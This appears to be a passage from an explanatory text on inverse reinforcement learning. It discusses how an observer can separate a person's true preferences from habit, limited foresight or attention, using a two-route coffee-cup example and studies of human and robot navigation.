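The wait reduced the habit by about four fifths. The estimates of v vary in sign, but v may not have changed. The smaller experiments had only 20 people each, so the margins of error on the log odds are 0.7 to 0.9.

A delay can be informative even if it doesn't eliminate the habit. Suppose that, with more time, the demonstrator in the two-route example takes the long route 20% of the time instead of 80%. Then v + b has fallen from 5.4 to 2.6. If v stayed the same and any remaining habit still favours the long route, v is at most 2.6, which is below 4, so the demonstrator was trapped before the delay.

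If a delay makes no difference, she may have a real preference, or she may never think of the other side, however long she waits. A delay can also change the cost. Someone with time to think may remember that the cup is full and start avoiding the short route, and the slower choices are then the better evidence about v. If repeating a successful movement is safer under a tight deadline, the observer may be wrong to attribute all of the reduction to habit.

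### Starting on the other route

An observer can also start the demonstrator on the short route and see whether it stays there. This is easy if the demonstrator is a computer program, since the observer can rerun it from a new initial guess. If the program returns a cost of 10 from one start and 14 from the other, the run that ended at 14 was trapped.

Ganesh and colleagues did the same with people, using forced trials for the tense and relaxed wrist, and participants stayed where they had started. Ganesh and colleagues knew which solution cost more. Without that knowledge, staying put is harder to interpret. If v = 8, the short route costs 18 and the long one 14, but a demonstrator that starts on the short route and only makes small improvements will stay trapped there. If a demonstrator stays on whichever route it starts on, its choice of route therefore carries no information about v,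 which could be zero or large.

A demonstrator who goes back to the long route may prefer it, but a strong memory can produce the same result, as it did for many of Ganesh's participants. One way to check which explanation is right is to give the demonstrator equal practice on both routes and repeat the test after a break.

### Showing the better route, and asking

A person may not know that the short route exists, so the observer can show it to her, as one might point out the cheaper peanuts to the shopper in Freedman and colleagues' example. If she adopts the short route and keeps using it when nobody is watching, her earlier choice was probably a trap. If she tries it several times and returns to the long one, her choice is better evidence that v is above 4, because she now knows both routes.

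Early reactions can mislead in either direction. She may copy the demonstration because she takes it as an instruction, or reject it because the movement is unfamiliar and clumsy at first, even though it would cost her less with practice. The observer may also have demonstrated a route that is better only by his own incomplete measure, like the relaxed downhill gait that saved energy but was probably less stable.

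Asking the person is easier, and she may mention a cost that the observer left out. Her answer is most useful for learning what she knew, such as whether she noticed that the left side was shorter. Her reasons are less reliable, since people can return to an old habit without noticing, as Ganesh's participants did. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite studies in which people's reports of their own values changed with the order of the questions, and others in which people overlooked their own biases. They conclude that an observer can't simply adopt a person's own judgment of how rational she is. Even if she says confidently that she prefers the right, she may have made up that explanation after noticing that she always goes right.

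### Models that separate the route from the motion

Some models include both a discrete choice of route and continuous motion within it. *Socially Compliant Mobile Robot Navigation via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kretzschmar, Spies and colleagues, 2016) presents one for people walking past each other. The model describes everyone's paths jointly, so a route specifies who passes whom and on which side.

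Within a route, the cost depends on travel time, speed, acceleration and closeness to people and obstacles. The model assumes the weights on these features are the same on every route. To fit them, the researchers found the best joint path on each route by gradient descent and drew random samples around it, so the sampler never had to cross the region of near-collisions between routes.

A separate maximum entropy model gives the probability of each route. Its features are the side on which people pass, how often someone walks through the middle of a group, and the cost of the best path on the route. For one person and one obstacle, it reduces to

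log odds of the long route = s − k × (extra cost of the long route)

where s is the weight on the side and k measures how strongly people respond to the difference in cost between routes. The two-route model without a habit term has k = 1 and s = 0. If people ignore cost when they choose a route, k is zero.

From one scene, the observer can't separate s from k, just as he can't separate v from b. When the long route costs 4 more and 80% of people take it, k = 1 requires s = 5.4, and k = 0.2 requires s = 2.2. If he finds a second scene in which the long route costs only 2 more, about 97% of people should take it if k = 1, but only about 86% if k = 0.2. The observer can therefore use scenes with different path lengths to tell whether people compare routes by cost.

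Kretzschmar and colleagues suggest that the side term s could capture a cultural preference for passing on one side, but it could equally capture a habit, since none of the model's features records what a person did last time. A convention is hard to classify in any case. Someone who keeps right because everyone else does avoids awkward encounters, so keeping right does benefit her, but only among people who share the convention.

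The researchers fitted the model to 81 encounters among four people walking around a room, and to 71 at a hotel entrance. It predicted paths better than three alternatives in encounters left out of the fit. Ten people who watched animations of walkers judged 79% of the real walks to be human, compared with 68% of those from the model and 35% of those from a standard simulation in which pedestrians repel each other.

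These tests measure prediction and realism, and capturing a habit improves both as much as capturing a preference does. The four people in the room had to memorize newspaper articles to distract them from how they were walking. Warburton and colleagues found less persistence when they reduced memory load, so the distraction may have increased the influence of habit in these recordings.

Later models also learn which route people take without separating habit from preference. *SHINE* (Martinez-Baselga, de Groot and colleagues, 2024) trained a neural network on recordings of pedestrians to estimate how far a proposed route is from the one a person would choose. The robot takes the route that looks most human, and a local optimizer then refines its path. Copying is reasonable here because people nearby will expect the robot to follow their habits as well as their preferences. It would be a poor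 way to decide how a robot should carry coffee across an empty room, where no one has those expectations.

*Multimodal Maximum Entropy Dynamic Games* (So, Stachowicz and Theodorou, 2022) keeps several locally optimal outcomes of an encounter and uses past observations to infer which one is under way. An observer can learn this way that someone is going right, but not why.

*Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) learns separate reward weights for each discrete kind of behaviour. This makes sense if people really want different things in each. But an observer who learned separate weights for two routes around an obstacle could no longer compare their costs directly, and that comparison defines a trap.

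### Models that include the limits of planning

A habit term captures a demonstrator's tendency to favour a route for some reason other than cost. Other models specify the reason, such as looking only a few steps ahead. In the two-route example, a person who doesn't plan as far as the end of the obstacle misses the long route's extra cost of 4. If she can see the cup, an aversion of v = 1.4 is enough for her to take the long route 80% of the time. With unlimited foresight, the same behaviour would require v = 5.4. Including her mild dislike of the cup, her full cost would be 11.4 on the short route and 14 on the long one, so she is trapped.

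If the cup is also out of view, the two routes look the same to her and she should take each half the time. Short planning can explain why she overlooks the better route, but not why she keeps choosing the same worse one.

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) let the planning depth vary from moment to moment. Their method learns one reward and several planners. In a simulated road-crossing task, the planners add up the reward over 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps and use a learned estimate for the reward after that. Another part of the model then learns how much weight to give each planner in each situation.

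For 52 people in the crossing task, the method predicted 64.7% of actions in new scenes, compared with 54.9% for a standard method that assumes unlimited foresight. For 47 people in a highway driving task, the figures were 71.8% and 62.9%. In these tasks, better assumptions about planning mostly improved the predictions and left the estimate of what people cared about nearly unchanged. The correlation between the two methods' inferred rewards was about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving, not far from the correlation between repeated runs of the same method. A trap like the one in the two-route example would be a harder test, because there the two assumptions lead to very different values of v.

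Good predictions are also weak evidence that a model has the right reward. A program that copied people's actions, without any reward, predicted 68.9% of them in the crossing task and 79.4% in the driving task. The inferred depth is uncertain too, since its change near another car in the driving task was only weakly reproducible between training runs. Kim, Jeong and colleagues suggest testing the depth measure by putting the same person under time pressure, which is a form of the planning-time test.

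A demonstrator may be limited by attention rather than foresight. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) simulated 100 trips by a driver who attended unequally to ice, cones and parked cars. The researchers then tried to explain the trips with a standard method that assumed full attention. They gave it the true reward and let it fit extra rewards, the driver's randomness and how much the driver discounts the future. It still couldn't capture the driver's behaviour. This is more encouraging than the coffee cup case, where a false aversion fits perfectly, because the observer can at least tell from a poor fit that something is wrong.

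*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) allows for limited rationality at two levels, in the discrete plan for a task and in the geometry of each movement. An observer using such a model could attribute passing the vase on the wrong side to the plan and a wobble to the movement. He would still have to specify in advance what kinds of planning mistakes people make.

### Why behaviour alone is not enough

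Armstrong and Mindermann prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person by a reward and a planner, where the planner is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. By their first theorem, for any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. The proof is to choose a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

In terms of cost, a demonstrator that always takes the long route could be any of these:

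| Planner | Cost |
|---|---|
| Starts on the long route and makes small improvements | Length only |
| Compares every route and takes the best | Length, plus an aversion to the cup |
| Takes the long route whatever the cost | None |
| Compares every route and takes the worst | The cost in the second row with its sign reversed |

The last two explanations look absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations doesn't exclude them. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and its reward. With a few extra lines that apply the planner to the reward, any such program can also generate the behaviour, so no explanation can be much simpler than a bare description of the behaviour. The third row is little more than that description, so it is among the simplest explanations. Reversing two signs also takes only a few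 lines, so the fourth row is about as simple as the second.

They also argue that a realistic account of a person is more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of her biases is. This claim is a conjecture supported by examples from psychology. All the results depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

Watching the person in more places doesn't remove the problem, because a planner that ignores the reward can simply list what she does in each place. Whatever a robot does on her behalf, her behaviour can't rule out a reward under which the robot loses at least half as much as it could possibly lose.

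### What modest assumptions add

Armstrong and Mindermann still hope that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward, together with enough data, will determine the rest. The tests in this section depend on such assumptions. The second factor of the likelihood assumes that people tend to lower their own cost through small changes, which excludes the planner that seeks the worst path. The reversal of trial order assumes that a person's cost for a given path doesn't depend on which way the obstacle was moving before.

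Under these assumptions, the observer can learn more by varying the conditions, for example by moving the cup from the short route to the long one. A demonstrator that went the long way only to avoid the cup will then switch to the short route almost every time, while one that did so because of b will still take the long route 80% of the time. The main risk is that rearranging the scene also makes a person think again, which would reduce b.

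An observer can't learn even a perfect planner's reward without seeing it act under different conditions. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that unlimited feedback in one environment can leave several possible rewards, some of which fail elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives conditions under which a reward that fits the training environment can take any value in a new one, wherever actions there have different effects. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that sufficiently different environments guarantee a reward that transfers, even if the observer can't determine it completely. The proof requires that no environment's table of transition probabilities be a weighted sum of the others'.

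Several demonstrators can also help separate planning from preferences. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) considers experts who share a reward but have different discount factors, which set how much each expert values the future. Searching in steps of 0.01, the researchers found that only the true discount factors allowed a single reward to reproduce all the experts' behavior. But with only two experts in a toy problem, every pair of discount factors had a reward that fitted. About 40% of those rewards led to large errors on new tasks.

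The method of Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator is from the optimum. They prove that adding demonstrators can only shrink the set of possible rewards. If the demonstrators cover enough different behaviour, the observer can recover the right set even though none of them is close to optimal.

In the two-route example, suppose w is 10 and two demonstrators share the same v. The first takes the best long path, and the observer assumes its cost is within 4 of the lowest possible. This rules out a negative v, which would mean the demonstrator liked the cup, because its path would then be more than 4 above the lowest possible cost. The second takes the short route a little carelessly, at a cost of 10.5 + v, and the observer assumes this is within 1 of the lowest possible. This rules out a v above 4.5, because its path would then cost over 1 more than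 the best long path. So v lies between 0 and 4.5, and for most of that range the first demonstrator is trapped.

An observer can also partly check assumptions about habit. If habit adds b to the log odds, its effect should be the same wherever the obstacle is. In their random block, Warburton and colleagues found no sign that the effect of the previous choice varied with the obstacle's position. In the ordered blocks, the difference between orders did vary with position, as expected if habit builds up and then reverses after a person switches sides.

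No check of this kind can rule out that a person's true cost includes a preference for repeating whatever she did last, because that cost fits every block of the experiment.
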